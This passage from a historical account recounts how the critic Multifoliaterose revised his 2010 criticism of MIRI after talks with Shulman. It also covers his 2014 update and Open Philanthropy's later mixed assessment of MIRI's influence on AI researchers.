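By October, Multifoliaterose regretted his approach. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, he listed eight mistakes, including starting during the Summit, when the staff were too busy to answer. Long conversations with Shulman had shown him that he had "crucial misconceptions" about the institute and had not known about some of its most valuable activities. He also explained that his one-in-a-billion estimate covered only an attempt by Yudkowsky and a dozen or fewer people to build a Friendly AI by themselves, not Yudkowsky's advocacy. MIRI later gave up the plan to have a small group build a Friendly AI by itself.

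In February 2014 he added a note to his original post. He wrote that he still thought his concerns had been legitimate, but that he had based them on a somewhat unrepresentative picture and they had mattered less than he had believed. He added that they did not apply to MIRI as it was in 2014.

Open Philanthropy was less sure of that two years later. In explaining its grant, it wrote that MIRI had often presented the problem in a way that made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of it, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It thought there could be more harm of this kind. It also credited MIRI with having inspired or helped a number of researchers doing useful work. Shulman had described roughly the same balance in 2010.
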